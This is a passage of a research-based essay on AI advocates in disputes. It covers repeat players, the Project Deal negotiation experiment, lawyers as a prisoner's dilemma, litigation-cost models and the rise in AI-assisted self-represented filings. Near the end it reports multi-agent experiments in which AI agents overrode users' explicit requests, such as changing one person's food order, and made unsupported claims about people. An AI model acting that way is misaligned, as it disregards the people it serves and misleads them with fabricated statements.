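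Some of a repeat player's advantages come from experience. The company has seen many damp cases, knows what records to keep before a dispute begins, and wrote the lease. It can hire specialists and spread their cost over all its cases. It deals with the same court staff every month, and its reputation helps it bargain, because a tenant who hears that it never settles easily may not try to negotiate.

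A party with many cases at stake has other advantages. If a disputed clause in the lease is worth £600 to one tenant, a ruling on it could be worth £300,000 to the company across its 500 flats. It would make sense for the company to spend far more on the case than the tenant could ever recover. The company could also offer the tenant with the strongest case £1,000 to settle, and wait for a weaker case to take to a judge. A tenant who needs the money now would have no reason to refuse. Galanter called this strategy "playing for rules", and over the years it would produce rulings that favour the company even if every judge were fair.

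Recent evidence from Massachusetts eviction filings between December 2019 and September 2022 fits the point about experience. *Professional Landlord Attorneys Result in Higher Costs for Tenants and More Evictions* (Pish, 2026, *Housing Studies*) found that landlords' lawyers who did a lot of eviction work finished cases faster than those who did little, and won more money and more completed evictions. The experienced lawyers also worked more often for corporate landlords, whose cases may differ in other ways, so skill may not explain all of the difference.

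Wealth also has a more direct effect, because it limits how much each party can investigate, as in Demougin and Deffains's model and the example of the landlord with 20 valuations and the tenant with five.

AI advocates could undo some of this. If its developer could lawfully learn from their cases, a model that has helped 100,000 tenants could give each tenant a repeat player's experience, with as much knowledge of damp cases as any landlord's lawyer has. But each tenant would still have only one case, so an advocate loyal to that tenant alone should recommend accepting the £1,000, even if refusing it would help thousands of others. Galanter's remedy was for people in this position to organise, as tenants' unions do, so that they could act with future cases in mind.

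### Project Deal: stronger and weaker AI negotiators

Court studies can't show how large a quality gap between AI advocates would be, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this directly in a market for second-hand goods at the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, told the AI model Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how to negotiate. For a week, their agents advertised, haggled and closed deals with one another on the office's messaging system, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

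Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know that the models differed, or which version was real, until they had finished a survey. The real version used only Opus agents. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

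The table shows what happened to people with an Opus agent compared with people who had Haiku.

| Outcome | With Opus rather than Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more | yes |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | yes |
| Chance that an item sold | about 7 points higher | no |
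| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | no |
| Fairness rating of a deal, from 1 to 7 | 4.05, against 4.06 for Haiku | practically identical |

The price differences, though small in dollars, came to about a fifth of a typical price, because half of all items sold for $12 or less. Some individual gaps were much bigger. The same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

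Telling an agent to be tough didn't clearly help. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for what they sold, but they had also asked for higher prices, and once Anthropic accounted for that, the effect could be chance. Aggressive buyers paid no less. This suggests that clever instructions may not make up for a weak model. However, Anthropic notes that the result seems to conflict with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed. The finding about model strength has more support, since a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues reached similar conclusions about model size and negotiating ability.

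People with the weaker advocate hardly noticed their disadvantage. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and could compare the results. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. If people can't tell that their advocate is weak, they won't complain or switch, and competition between companies may do little to close the gap. Perceived fairness would be a particularly poor warning sign of this gap.

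The average fairness rating is hard to interpret, though, because the scale ran from unfair to one party, through 4, to unfair to the other. An average near 4 could mean that everybody thought the deals were fair, or that about as many people thought they favoured the buyer as thought they favoured the seller. The rankings and satisfaction scores don't have this problem, but they come from few people, since only 52 of the 69 finished the survey.

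There are other reasons to generalise cautiously. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading items such as snowboards and ping-pong balls with colleagues, and none risked losing anything as important as a home. One asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted to seem nice. Anthropic made both models, and newer ones have since replaced Opus 4.5 at the frontier. The price estimates use only completed deals, so they may overstate the effect of negotiating skill if Opus was also better at finding promising trades. The experiment measured the gap between the two models, but nobody negotiated in person for comparison, so it cannot show whether Haiku was better than having no agent.

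### Would companies and states just buy stronger advocates?

Jan Kulveit doubts AI delegates largely because of this quality gap. As an illustration, Kulveit supposes that people now hold 60 percent of the power to act in the world, that companies and states hold 20 percent each, and that every person then gets a loyal AI representative. If companies and states get none, individuals gain, but it's hard to see why the organisations that pay for AI would go without. If they do get representatives, the quality of each one will probably depend on how much computing its principal can buy.

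Rich companies already have better lawyers, but Kulveit argues that human brains currently limit this advantage. A large company's legal team is often only about as clever as its cleverest member, so an outsider can sometimes outwit it. Companies also make worse decisions than their size would suggest, because they have to spread each decision over many employees, who lose information and get in each other's way. AI could remove both limits for the company, while the individual is left with a cheap model facing an expensive one that runs for as long as necessary.

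Banning the stronger models would not be enough either. Kulveit expects that a company could run many copies of a permitted model, sharing information and working towards one goal. Individuals' representatives would each have a different goal and struggle to act together. Kulveit concludes that people would need something like a state that is on its citizens' side, though representatives would still be worth having.

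The argument is strongest for contests with no natural end, such as lobbying over housing law, where there is always another consultation to answer or official to persuade. It is weaker for the damp flat, because the number of relevant documents is limited. Once the tenant's advocate has the inspector's report and the plumber's email, a landlord who buys 100 times as much computing may find nothing to add.

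Most tenants today face a landlord's lawyer without a lawyer of their own. If a cheap AI advocate achieved even part of what lawyers did in the New York trial, tenants would be much better off than they are now, even if the landlord's advocate remained better. But the Memphis and Massachusetts trials are a reason not to count on the New York result everywhere.

Suppose each side's chance of winning a dispute is its share of the total skill. A tenant with a skill of 1 against a landlord with 9 wins 10 percent of the time. An AI advocate that raises the tenant's skill to 9 raises that chance to 50 percent. If the landlord then pays to raise their own skill to 81, the tenant's chance falls back to 10 percent. But if skill beyond 9 makes no difference, because there is nothing left to find or explain, the tenant's chance stays at 50 percent. Kulveit's worry applies to disputes where extra skill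 keeps helping, and the case for a cheap minimum is much stronger in disputes where it stops helping.

We can't tell them apart from Project Deal's results, because it compared only two models. A more useful experiment would put the same opponent against people with no AI, people with a basic model and people with a strong one. If most of the improvement came between no AI and the basic model, that would favour giving everyone at least a cheap, basic model. Researchers could then give the opponent ten and 100 times as much computing power and see whether its advantage kept growing. They should include some disputes with a known right answer, to tell when a stronger advocate was winning cases it deserved to lose. To test the point about coordination, they could set 100 copies of a model working for one landlord against 100 copies working for separate tenants.

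Kulveit agrees that the effect of unequal AI is unclear and would like to see this kind of work. Kulveit's research group tried having various AIs bargain with each other, but had to cut the project to almost nothing for lack of money. Even good laboratory results would not show how landlords respond over time. To study that, researchers would have to compare courts that offer tenants free AI advocates with similar courts that do not. They would have to follow both for several years, recording what landlords spend on their own advocates and whether the tenants' early gains last.

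## If everyone has a good advocate, do the benefits cancel out?

If the landlord and the tenant had equally good advocates, each advocate might undo what the other achieved. Both parties would then end up much as they would have without advocates, except that both would have paid for one. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each party does better by hiring an advocate whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both hire one than if neither does. Lawyers are a useful test of whether this happens in real disputes, because some parties hire them and others don't.

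### Why both sides hire a lawyer

*Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) describes the incentives of a union and an employer who take a pay dispute to an arbitrator. A lawyer costs x, and if only one side hires one, the expected award moves towards that side by a. If both sides hire lawyers, the two shifts cancel. The table shows what each side gains or loses compared with a dispute without lawyers, with the employer's result first.

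| | Union has no lawyer | Union has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer has no lawyer | 0, 0 | −a, a − x |
| Employer has a lawyer | a − x, −a | −x, −x |

The same table applies to the damp flat. Suppose a lawyer can move the rent refund by £300 and costs £100. If the landlord has no lawyer, a tenant who hires one gains £200. If the landlord has one, a tenant without a lawyer loses £300, while a tenant with one loses only the £100 fee. The tenant is £200 better off hiring in either case, and so is the landlord. They both hire, the refund is the same as if neither had, and each is £100 poorer. This happens whenever a is larger than x.

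The two lawyers may not be equally effective. If the landlord's lawyer could move the refund by £450 and the tenant's by only £300, and both sides hired one, the landlord would finish £50 ahead after paying the fee and the tenant would finish £250 behind. The landlord would then have no reason to agree to do without lawyers. Both sides gain from such an agreement only if the difference between their advocates is worth less than the fee.

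A truce is also easier between people who will meet again. A union and an employer negotiate every few years, so either can punish the other next time for breaking an agreement. Some union contracts send certain complaints to a faster kind of arbitration that usually bans lawyers. A tenant who expects to be in court only once has no later chance to punish the landlord for breaking an agreement.

### Four kinds of dispute

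Ashenfelter and colleagues tested this on pay disputes in New Jersey. From 1978 to 1995, police officers and firefighters who could not agree with their town on pay normally went to "final-offer" arbitration. Each side proposed a pay rise, and the arbitrator had to choose one of the two. For 814 cases, the records showed which sides had used a lawyer.

They also collected results from three earlier studies: 755 arbitrations over dismissed workers, a court scheme in Pittsburgh for claims such as debts and injuries, and custody disputes in two California counties. The table below gives the results for one side of each type of dispute. The Pittsburgh row shows the share of the claimed money that arbitrators awarded, and the other rows show the percentage of cases that side won.

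| Dispute, and whose result it is | Neither has a lawyer | Only this side has one | Only the other side has one | Both have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in New Jersey (union) | 59 | 81 | 29 | 55 |
| Dismissals (union) | 57 | 75 | 46 | 65 |
| Money claims in Pittsburgh (plaintiff) | 60 | 82 | 24 | 65 |
| Custody in California (mother) | 75 | 86 | 49 | 65 |

Having the only lawyer helped a great deal in all four rows. When both sides had lawyers, the results were within ten points of the results when neither side had one, and in the first three rows that difference was not statistically significant. So the lawyers' effects on who won did mostly cancel out.

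The New Jersey data are the most useful because they include the parties' offers in 620 cases. After adjusting for those offers, Ashenfelter and colleagues found that a lawyer raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. A union's lawyer raised the pay increase that arbitrators preferred by about 2.1 percentage points, and an employer's lawyer lowered it by about 2.5. A permanent pay increase of one percent was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer over time. A union typically paid about $5,000 in fees and an employer up to $15,000, so a lawyer was worth hiring for a group of only five to ten officers.

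Lawyers were not randomly assigned in these studies, so the parties who had one may have differed in other ways. This is a particular problem for the custody figures because nearly every mother in that study wanted custody, but not every father did. A father's having a lawyer may therefore partly reflect that he wanted custody. The neither-side column for New Jersey also has a small sample, since only 61 cases there went ahead without any lawyer.

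The Pittsburgh figures are in money, so the lawyer's fee can be subtracted. American plaintiffs' lawyers traditionally take a third of what they win. A plaintiff with the only lawyer would therefore keep about 55 percent of the claim, slightly less than the 60 percent expected if neither side had one. When the defendant had a lawyer, though, hiring one raised what the plaintiff kept from 24 to 43 percent, so these plaintiffs needed a lawyer mainly for defence. This isn't strictly a prisoner's dilemma for them, since they did at least as well without a lawyer if the defendant had none. But a defendant who was the only one to hire a lawyer could cut the award from 60 to 24 percent of the claim, so defendants would probably have broken any agreement to do without lawyers.

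### What else the lawyers may have done

Unions won a little under 60 percent of the New Jersey disputes with or without lawyers on both sides, but lawyers may still have affected which disputes they won. If lawyers brought out better evidence, unions with stronger cases might have won more often and those with weaker cases less often, leaving the average unchanged. Ashenfelter and colleagues think results probably vary less when both sides research a case properly. We can't tell from their records whether decisions became more accurate, because there is no independent measure of what a police officer in New Jersey should have earned. In the AI debates that Khan and colleagues ran, judges did become more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive, so at least some of the extra effort may improve accuracy even when it gives neither side an advantage.

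Lawyers can also give overconfident clients realistic expectations. Ashenfelter and colleagues looked for this effect in the gap between the two sides' final offers. In the first six years of the scheme, the union's figure was usually two to three percentage points above the employer's. The gap was about 0.6 points smaller when the employer had a lawyer, which suggests that lawyers persuaded some towns to make more generous offers. This effect disappeared after 1983, and union lawyers never had a measurable effect on the gap.

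Meanwhile, lawyers became more common. Both sides had a lawyer in 30 percent of cases in 1978 and in 67 percent between 1990 and 1995. By the end, each side used one in about 90 percent of cases. Most of the growth came from employers, who seem to have learned slowly that going without a lawyer was risky. Ashenfelter and colleagues conclude that lawyers may have done something productive at first, but later served mainly to sway the arbitrator.

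One reading is that towns stopped needing lawyers to tell them what arbitrators would accept once they had seen enough decisions themselves. If so, the benefit might last longer for tenants, because a tenant who goes to court only once is as inexperienced as the towns were in 1978. An AI advocate that tells a tenant at the start that a claim is worth about £400, not the £900 the tenant had in mind, could make a settlement more likely, however many other tenants have already had similar cases.

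### When an advocate costs almost nothing

All these figures come from human lawyers, so applying them to AI is an inference. In the simple table, a very cheap advocate nearly eliminates the problem. If an AI advocate costs £1 instead of £100 and still moves the refund by £300, both sides have an even stronger reason to use one, but when both do, each loses only £1.

A low price also makes the two sides less likely to agree to go without advocates. When a lawyer costs £100, a landlord who would gain £50 from having a better lawyer than the tenant's would prefer that neither side had one. If an advocate with the same advantage costs £1, the landlord would rather both sides used one. At that price, almost any difference in quality is enough to make the side with the better advocate refuse such an agreement.

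The speed of AI advocates might instead help both sides hold back. Ashenfelter and colleagues point out that the dilemma depends on delay, because nobody gains by hiring first if the other side can respond at once. New Jersey cases lasted months, and a party could get well ahead before its opponent found a lawyer. An AI advocate can start work in seconds. In principle, a landlord and tenant could both refrain from using one, each knowing that the other would respond immediately. But each would need to be able to tell whether the other was using an AI advocate, and a letter drafted by AI may look like any other letter.

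The simple table leaves out two things that matter more as the price of an advocate falls. First, parties choose how much of an advocate's time to buy as well as whether to hire one. Second, an arbiter has to deal with whatever the advocates produce, and the table includes only the parties' own costs.

Ashenfelter and colleagues partly deal with the first of these by letting *a* grow with spending. A party should then keep spending until the last pound improves its expected result by only a pound. Cheaper AI does not necessarily reduce total spending, because each pound buys much more work, and the extra work may be worth buying.

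### A contest over a fixed sum

Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, works this out for a contest in which each side's share of the disputed money equals its share of the total effort. Suppose V is the amount in dispute, c is the cost of a unit of effort, and the tenant and landlord put in efforts T and L. In a purely adversarial procedure, the tenant ends up with

V × T / (T + L) − cT

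and the landlord faces the mirror image of this. When each chooses the best response to the other, both put in an effort of V/(4c). At a cost of c per unit, each of them spends V/4, so together they spend half the amount in dispute.

In this result, the amount each side spends does not depend on the price of effort. If the landlord and tenant are fighting over £600 and a lawyer's hour costs £50, each buys three hours and spends £150. If AI provides the equivalent of an hour for 50p, each buys 300 hours' worth and still spends £150. In both cases they divide the £600 equally, which they could have done without spending anything.

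The waste grows with the number of rivals. Parisi finds that N parties competing for the same fixed sum together spend a fraction (N − 1)/N of it. If the forty households with the leaking roof competed this way for a repair fund of £40,000, they would spend £39,000, or £975 each, to win an average of £1,000. If they formed two organised groups, one for the roof and one for the boiler, they would spend as much as two parties, £20,000 in total. Giving everyone a separate advocate could therefore be much more wasteful than giving each group one.

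An active judge reduces the waste in this model. If half the decision rests on evidence the judge gathers, the landlord and tenant compete over only half the money and spend £150 between them instead of £300. Stricter scrutiny of the parties' evidence has a similar effect. But the judge's investigation costs money too, and the parties' efforts may help the judge get the answer right. Parisi concludes that a mixture is probably best, with more weight on the judge when there are many rivals or the court is good at finding facts.

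The result that cheaper effort saves nothing depends on extra effort always helping, which may not be true for the damp flat, where there are few documents. If each side can find everything relevant in 20 hours, AI at 50p an hour would cost each side £10, and their combined cost would fall from £300 to £20.

### What students spent

Guerra and colleagues tested whether a more active judge reduces legal spending, in an experiment with 234 students in Switzerland. In each round, one student played a doctor and another a patient. The doctor could pay to be careful, which made a medical error less likely. After an error, the patient claimed 100 points in damages, and both sides decided at the same time how much to spend on the case.

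A computer acted as the judge. It gave the side in the right (a careful doctor or a careless doctor's patient) a head start of 20 points under the adversarial rule and 70 under the inquisitorial rule. The side with the higher total won. Unlike Parisi's contest, this one had a single winner, but both sides still lost whatever they had spent.

The students spent an average of 53.1 points each under the adversarial rule and 40.6 under the inquisitorial rule, compared with theoretical predictions of 40 and 15. Two adversarial opponents therefore spent about 106 points between them on a dispute worth 100. Spending fell as the students gained experience, so some of the excess was probably due to inexperience. A tenant with one case in a lifetime would not have the chance to learn this way, though a model that had handled many cases might.

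In another version, the students could first try to settle. More pairs settled under the adversarial rule (51.0 percent, compared with 43.5 percent under the inquisitorial rule), perhaps because they had more to lose in court. Those who failed to settle then spent even more, 74.6 points each compared with 50.9. Averaged over all disputes, including the settled ones, spending was roughly 73 points per dispute under the adversarial rule and 58 under the inquisitorial rule, so the extra settlements offset only part of the extra spending.

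The experiment assumes that the judge favours the right party. Careful doctors won more often under the inquisitorial rule, but the computer had given them a larger head start, so this is no evidence that real investigating judges are more accurate. The parties also spent less under this rule, but in the model behind the experiment, that is because the contest is lopsided, whichever side has the advantage. A judge who gave 70 points to the wrong party would reduce spending just as much. Guerra and colleagues counted only the parties' spending, which leaves out the cost of a more active judge.

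### Would cheaper legal work make results cheaper?

In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to set off a similar race in American law. They distinguish outputs, such as motions and contracts, from outcomes, such as a settled dispute. AI can make outputs much cheaper. But if the outcome depends on doing better than the other side, each side will use the savings to produce more, and winning may cost about as much as before. Rules against practising law without a licence may also keep AI advocates from the people who need them.

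Their main historical example is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Searchable digital files could have made this cheaper, but the number of files grew enormously, and lawyers found they could wear down an opponent by asking for too much or by hiding the useful pages among useless ones. One association of defence lawyers estimated that parties handed over more than 1,000 pages for every page used at trial. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average costs in large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008.

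This evidence is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. The companies may have faced more lawsuits, or more complicated ones, and Curl and colleagues accept that it is hard to know what effect digital files had. Their example of contracts has the same weakness. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016, but some of the extra pages may protect the merging companies from real risks.

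In Parisi's model, effort only improves a party's own case. In the discovery example, a party can also make the opponent's work more expensive, and a party with higher costs usually settles on worse terms. A landlord's AI advocate could send the tenant 3,000 pages of maintenance records just to raise the tenant's costs. If the tenant also had an AI advocate, it could read them all within hours, so this tactic might stop working. It would still work against a tenant without one.

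Curl and colleagues' argument is strongest where both sides already have lawyers. Many people have no lawyer, and an AI advocate would help them against opponents who already have one. Suppose the landlord in the first example has a £100 lawyer and the tenant has none. The tenant is £300 worse off than if neither had a lawyer, and the landlord is £200 better off. If the tenant then gets an equally effective AI advocate for £1, the two advocates cancel each other out. The landlord now loses the £100 fee, and the tenant's loss falls to £1, a gain of £299.

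The earlier arbitration figures give an idea of how large this gain could be. Pittsburgh plaintiffs who faced a defendant's lawyer received 24 percent of their claim without their own lawyer and 65 percent with one. Debt cases may offer even more room for improvement. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70 percent of people sued over debts in America lose because they never respond, even though responding is not complicated and many of the claims have no merit. Debt collectors had already used technology to file more cheaply, and their lawsuits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. If debtors were better defended, collectors might drop their weakest claims.

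A tenant who gains an advocate is better off, but the judge has more to read. Curl and colleagues think that even if legal work became almost free, judges' time would still limit how quickly courts could decide cases. They cite legal scholar Yonathan Arbel's rough estimate that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold.

### Who has been filing in American federal courts

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those filed by prisoners. The share in which someone represented themselves had long been about 11 percent but reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. There were 41,490 such cases that year, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*.

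The growth was in cases where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit claims. There was no growth in patent and securities cases, which need more expertise. Shah and Levy also ran AI-detection software on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It found AI text in 1 percent of the complaints from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026.

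Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found nearly the same rise using 2.8 million cases. People without lawyers brought an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 6,423 afterwards, an increase of 55 percent. Cases brought by lawyers fell slightly, so the total rose by only about 3 percent. This is nowhere near a doubling, though the average doesn't show a steep recent climb. By the last quarter of the 2025 financial year, plaintiffs without lawyers accounted for 22.3 percent of cases.

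A judge who sees a modest increase in cases can face a much larger increase in paperwork, as Curl and colleagues feared. Shah and Levy counted the entries, such as motions, replies and orders, that courts recorded in the first 180 days of these cases. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of entries per court was 158 percent above its average before AI, and the cases were not finishing any faster.

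It is less certain how much of this was caused by AI. Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI was the cause, because everyone got access to these tools at once, leaving no similar group without them for comparison. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests other causes, including rising household debt and the federal government's retreat from bringing consumer and civil rights cases itself. It notes that the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that the share of people without lawyers had also climbed from 10 to 14 percent between 2008 and 2012.

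Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, partly because the published test of this one did not use legal documents. Shah and Levy partly addressed that objection by running the detector on 800 complaints from before the AI period, and it wrongly flagged only one. If the detector misses reworded AI text, the true share in 2026 is above 18 percent.

Cohen-Sasson's figures suggest a rough limit on how much of the growth visible AI writing can explain. Cases rose from 4,152 to 6,423, so about 35 percent of the recent cases are growth. Among complaints not written on a court form, about 14 percent had an AI-like style beyond what one would expect from earlier years. Even if none of those people would have sued without AI, they would account for less than half the growth. The comparison is rough because the 14 percent comes from two categories of case. It also misses anyone who asked a chatbot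 whether they had a claim and then wrote the complaint themselves.

### Valid claims and unfounded ones

More claims could mean that people with good cases are now reaching court, or that people with bad ones find it easier to file. Cohen-Sasson compared complaints written in an AI-like style with other recent complaints by people without lawyers. The AI-like ones cited more law, with 6 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4, but did somewhat worse. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the AI-like ones and 53.6 percent of the others, and the AI-like ones more often ended before the defendant replied.

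Very few plaintiffs won a judgment, with or without an AI-like complaint. Where the court clearly ruled for one side, plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of the cases with an AI-like complaint and 8.4 percent of those without. That difference could easily be chance, because only 47 of these cases had AI-like complaints. The AI-like complaints looked more professional, but there is no sign that they brought the gain a good lawyer might bring.

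These figures do not show that AI harms a person's case, because the same case might have done just as badly without it. People who would never have sued before may have weaker claims on average, and 79 percent of the AI-like complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 percent of the others. Some people write in this style without AI, so the comparison partly mixes the two groups. Many recent cases are also still open, and cases that end quickly may be more likely to end in dismissal.

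A dismissal doesn't prove that a claim was unfounded. Cohen-Sasson's definition includes cases that people failed to pursue and cases they brought in a court without the power to hear them. A valid claim may also end in a settlement instead of a judgment. Among complaints that had ended, about 39% of the AI-like ones and about 46% of other self-represented ones ended in some way other than dismissal, including settlements, withdrawals and judgments. On this evidence, AI has probably brought in a somewhat weaker mix of claims, but the difference is small compared with how badly people without lawyers do in general.

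The number of successful claims can still grow, as Cohen-Sasson points out, if more people sue and their chance of winning stays the same. A 55 percent rise in cases would then eventually produce 55 percent more wins and 55 percent more losses. Georgetown Law goes further and argues that Shah and Levy's data show people without lawyers losing slightly less often and settling slightly more often than before. Shah and Levy see little change in the quality of these cases. On either reading, the average claim does not seem to have become much worse.

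The gains do not seem to have gone mainly to the poorest people. The share of self-represented cases in which the plaintiff got a filing fee waiver because of low income fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. The records also cover only people who bring lawsuits. Most of the tenants and debtors who could gain from an AI advocate are defendants in state courts, so these numbers would not change if more of them defended themselves.

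### The queue at employment tribunals

Claims to Britain's employment tribunals have risen more sharply. In the year to March 2026, the tribunals received about 50,000 claims from individuals and closed about 26,000, according to Workplace Journal's *Employment tribunal caseload hits record high in 2025/26* (2026). That left 64,000 open, 55 percent more than a year earlier. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2026) reports that new claims rose 39 percent over the year and the number closed fell 12 percent. The official *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* (2026) reports 28 percent more new claims in the next quarter than in the same quarter of 2025, and 6 percent fewer closed.

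None of these figures shows which claims people wrote with AI or which claims were valid. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper cites government statistics from 2023 in which one case in three involved someone representing themselves, but a single figure can't show whether AI has changed that share. A weak job market or greater awareness of employment rights could also lead to more claims.

The extra claims explain only part of the backlog. If new claims rose by 39 percent to 50,000, there were about 36,000 the year before. Had they stayed at that level, the tribunals would still have received about 10,000 more claims than they closed, instead of 24,000 more. So the increase accounts for a little over half of the shortfall. The rest arose because the tribunals were already failing to keep up and then slowed down.

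The cause of the delay makes little difference to the people waiting. Legal Futures' *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall* puts the average time to close a claim at 59.6 weeks in April 2026, almost three months longer than a year earlier. The simple table of lawyers' costs leaves out delays like this, which could easily outweigh what AI saves. If a court that can just keep up with 100 new cases a month starts receiving 139, it will have 468 cases waiting after a year, or nearly five months' work.

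Each person who files has little reason to consider the delay, because it falls mostly on other people. A worker with a strong claim for unpaid wages gains by filing it. If an AI advocate makes filing almost free, a worker with a one-in-twenty chance of winning also gains by filing, but that claim lengthens the first worker's wait. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma between landlord and tenant, except that these people are on the same side of different cases. They will probably never meet, and their advocates have no reason to talk to one another.

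## What happens when many AI agents must share or agree?

Workers waiting for the same tribunal may never meet, but the forty households with a leaking roof and one repair fund would have to deal with each other. Even if each household had its own AI agent, the agents would still have to divide a sum that can't pay for everything. In experiments from 2026, AI agents in similar positions shared computing time, a clinic's calendar or a pair of roads, and they often wasted what they shared. It is less clear that they did so because each was serving a different person.

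### One agent for everybody, or one each

Researchers compared the two arrangements using 77 scenarios and five frontier models. In one, a single AI agent, called a coordinator, received every user's request and acted for the whole group. In the other, a peer-to-peer team, each agent served one user and could message the others. The researchers also ran silent teams, whose agents could not send messages.

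In 25 of the scenarios, between 4 and 16 users shared an overnight computing budget. In one of these, four users had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens (the chunks of text that language models process), but the budget was 100 million. Another 24 took place in a clinic with a full calendar, where agents at separate desks had to move routine appointments to fit in urgent patients, then rebook the people they had moved. In another 25, a group shared a food order, a restaurant booking or a trip, and one person had made a particular request. In the last three, software developers had limited time to test and merge their changes before a release.

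Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them.

| Shared resource | What the score measures | Peer-to-peer team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 30% | 64% |
| Software release, most crowded scenario | Share of the best achievable value | 65% | 79% |
| Group orders and bookings | How often the result honoured the request | 44% | 88% |

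The gap between the teams and the coordinator was smaller when resources were less scarce. In the two release scenarios with a second testing machine, the teams reached 89 and 91 percent of the best value, while the coordinator reached 98 and 100 percent. Without messages, teams collapsed completely in two of the four settings.

Teams also used a lot of tokens. Running 74 of the scenarios once in every arrangement took about 5.4 billion tokens, of which the peer-to-peer teams used about 3.4 billion.

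### How the teams went wrong

In the computing scenarios, the most common problem in large teams was that agents did nothing. When the token budget covers only a third of the work, an agent has to cancel jobs early. If none does, all the jobs start, the tokens run out, and the half-finished jobs are worth nothing. The share of agents that ever acted fell as teams grew. In 96 percent of runs with teams of 16 agents running GPT-5.6-terra, no agent tried to do anything in the last third of the night.

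In the group orders, messages often arrived too late. The agent placing the order was sent the request in 94 to 99 percent of completed runs, but received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. This was partly because the software delivered messages to an agent only when its current turn ended, and the agent could check out before then. Agents that had received the request honoured it 56 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 19 to 36 percent for those that hadn't, so late messages explain much of the failure but not all of it.

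Agents also overrode each other. In one scenario, Darius, who has coeliac disease, had asked his colleagues not to spend their shared budget on an expensive gluten-free meal for him, because two plain side dishes would do. The order that respected this request cost $91.90 of the $92 available. An agent would override him by removing one of his sides or adding the expensive meal. Across all the group orders, agents made at least one such change in 65 to 77 percent of runs, depending on the model. In one run, a team of Claude Sonnet 5 agents made 519 such changes.

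In more than half the runs with Claude models, an agent also made a claim about a person that was not supported by anything it had seen. Claude Opus 5 identified these fabrications, including those in its own teams' runs, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human judgments. They could not establish that fabrications or overrides caused the poor results.

The clinic scenarios split the facts of a case among different agents. In one, a man rings to move next week's blood test. His daughter rings another desk about her inhaler and mentions that he has just started an antibiotic. That antibiotic can interact dangerously with his blood thinner, so he needs the test today. Sonnet 5 teams missed the deadline for 13 percent of urgent patients when each patient's own call contained all the facts, and for 55 percent when the facts came through different calls. Opus 5 teams missed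 it for about a quarter either way, so something other than scattered information caused their misses.

### What closed the gap

In the clinic, the researchers improved the teams' results with better instructions alone. They told each desk to look for a routine appointment to move before closing the call of a patient who needed care that day, and added other practical rules about when to book and whom to tell. In one comparison, this raised the teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's. The coordinator never received these instructions, so it might have improved too.

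Changing the software helped with group orders. The researchers repeated failed runs, this time blocking checkout while the agent had unread messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73 percent of the repeats. Repeating the runs with no change gave 45 percent, so some of the original failures were due to chance. Written house rules, such as not changing another person's items without asking, helped less. They raised the teams' overall rate from 44 to 58 percent for Opus 5 and from 37 to 61 percent for Sonnet 5, while the coordinators reached 88 and 75 percent without the rules.

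Some fixes helped one model much more than another. In the most crowded software release, telling the agents which changes mattered most raised Opus 5 teams from 65 to 97 percent of the best value, but Sonnet 5 teams only from 55 to 67 percent. Also telling whoever was last in the order to stand down raised Sonnet 5 teams to 95 percent but lowered Opus 5 teams to 83 percent. Adding a lead agent helped computing teams of every size, but without guidance it worsened results in the crowded release. When all the agents knew the order of priority and the lead dropped the last change from the release, teams of both models reached 95 or 96 percent. The release results with these added instructions come from only four or five runs each.

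### A cost of partisanship, or of poor coordination?

The agents in these scenarios weren't full advocates, because nobody told them to win. Their users were often relaxed. In the scenario with 92 jobs, one user said Friday would be fine, and another told their agent to drop as many jobs as it needed to. Some requests in the group orders were generous, such as Darius's and an offer to pay more than an even share of a trip. Hard bargaining doesn't explain why a team would ignore requests like these.

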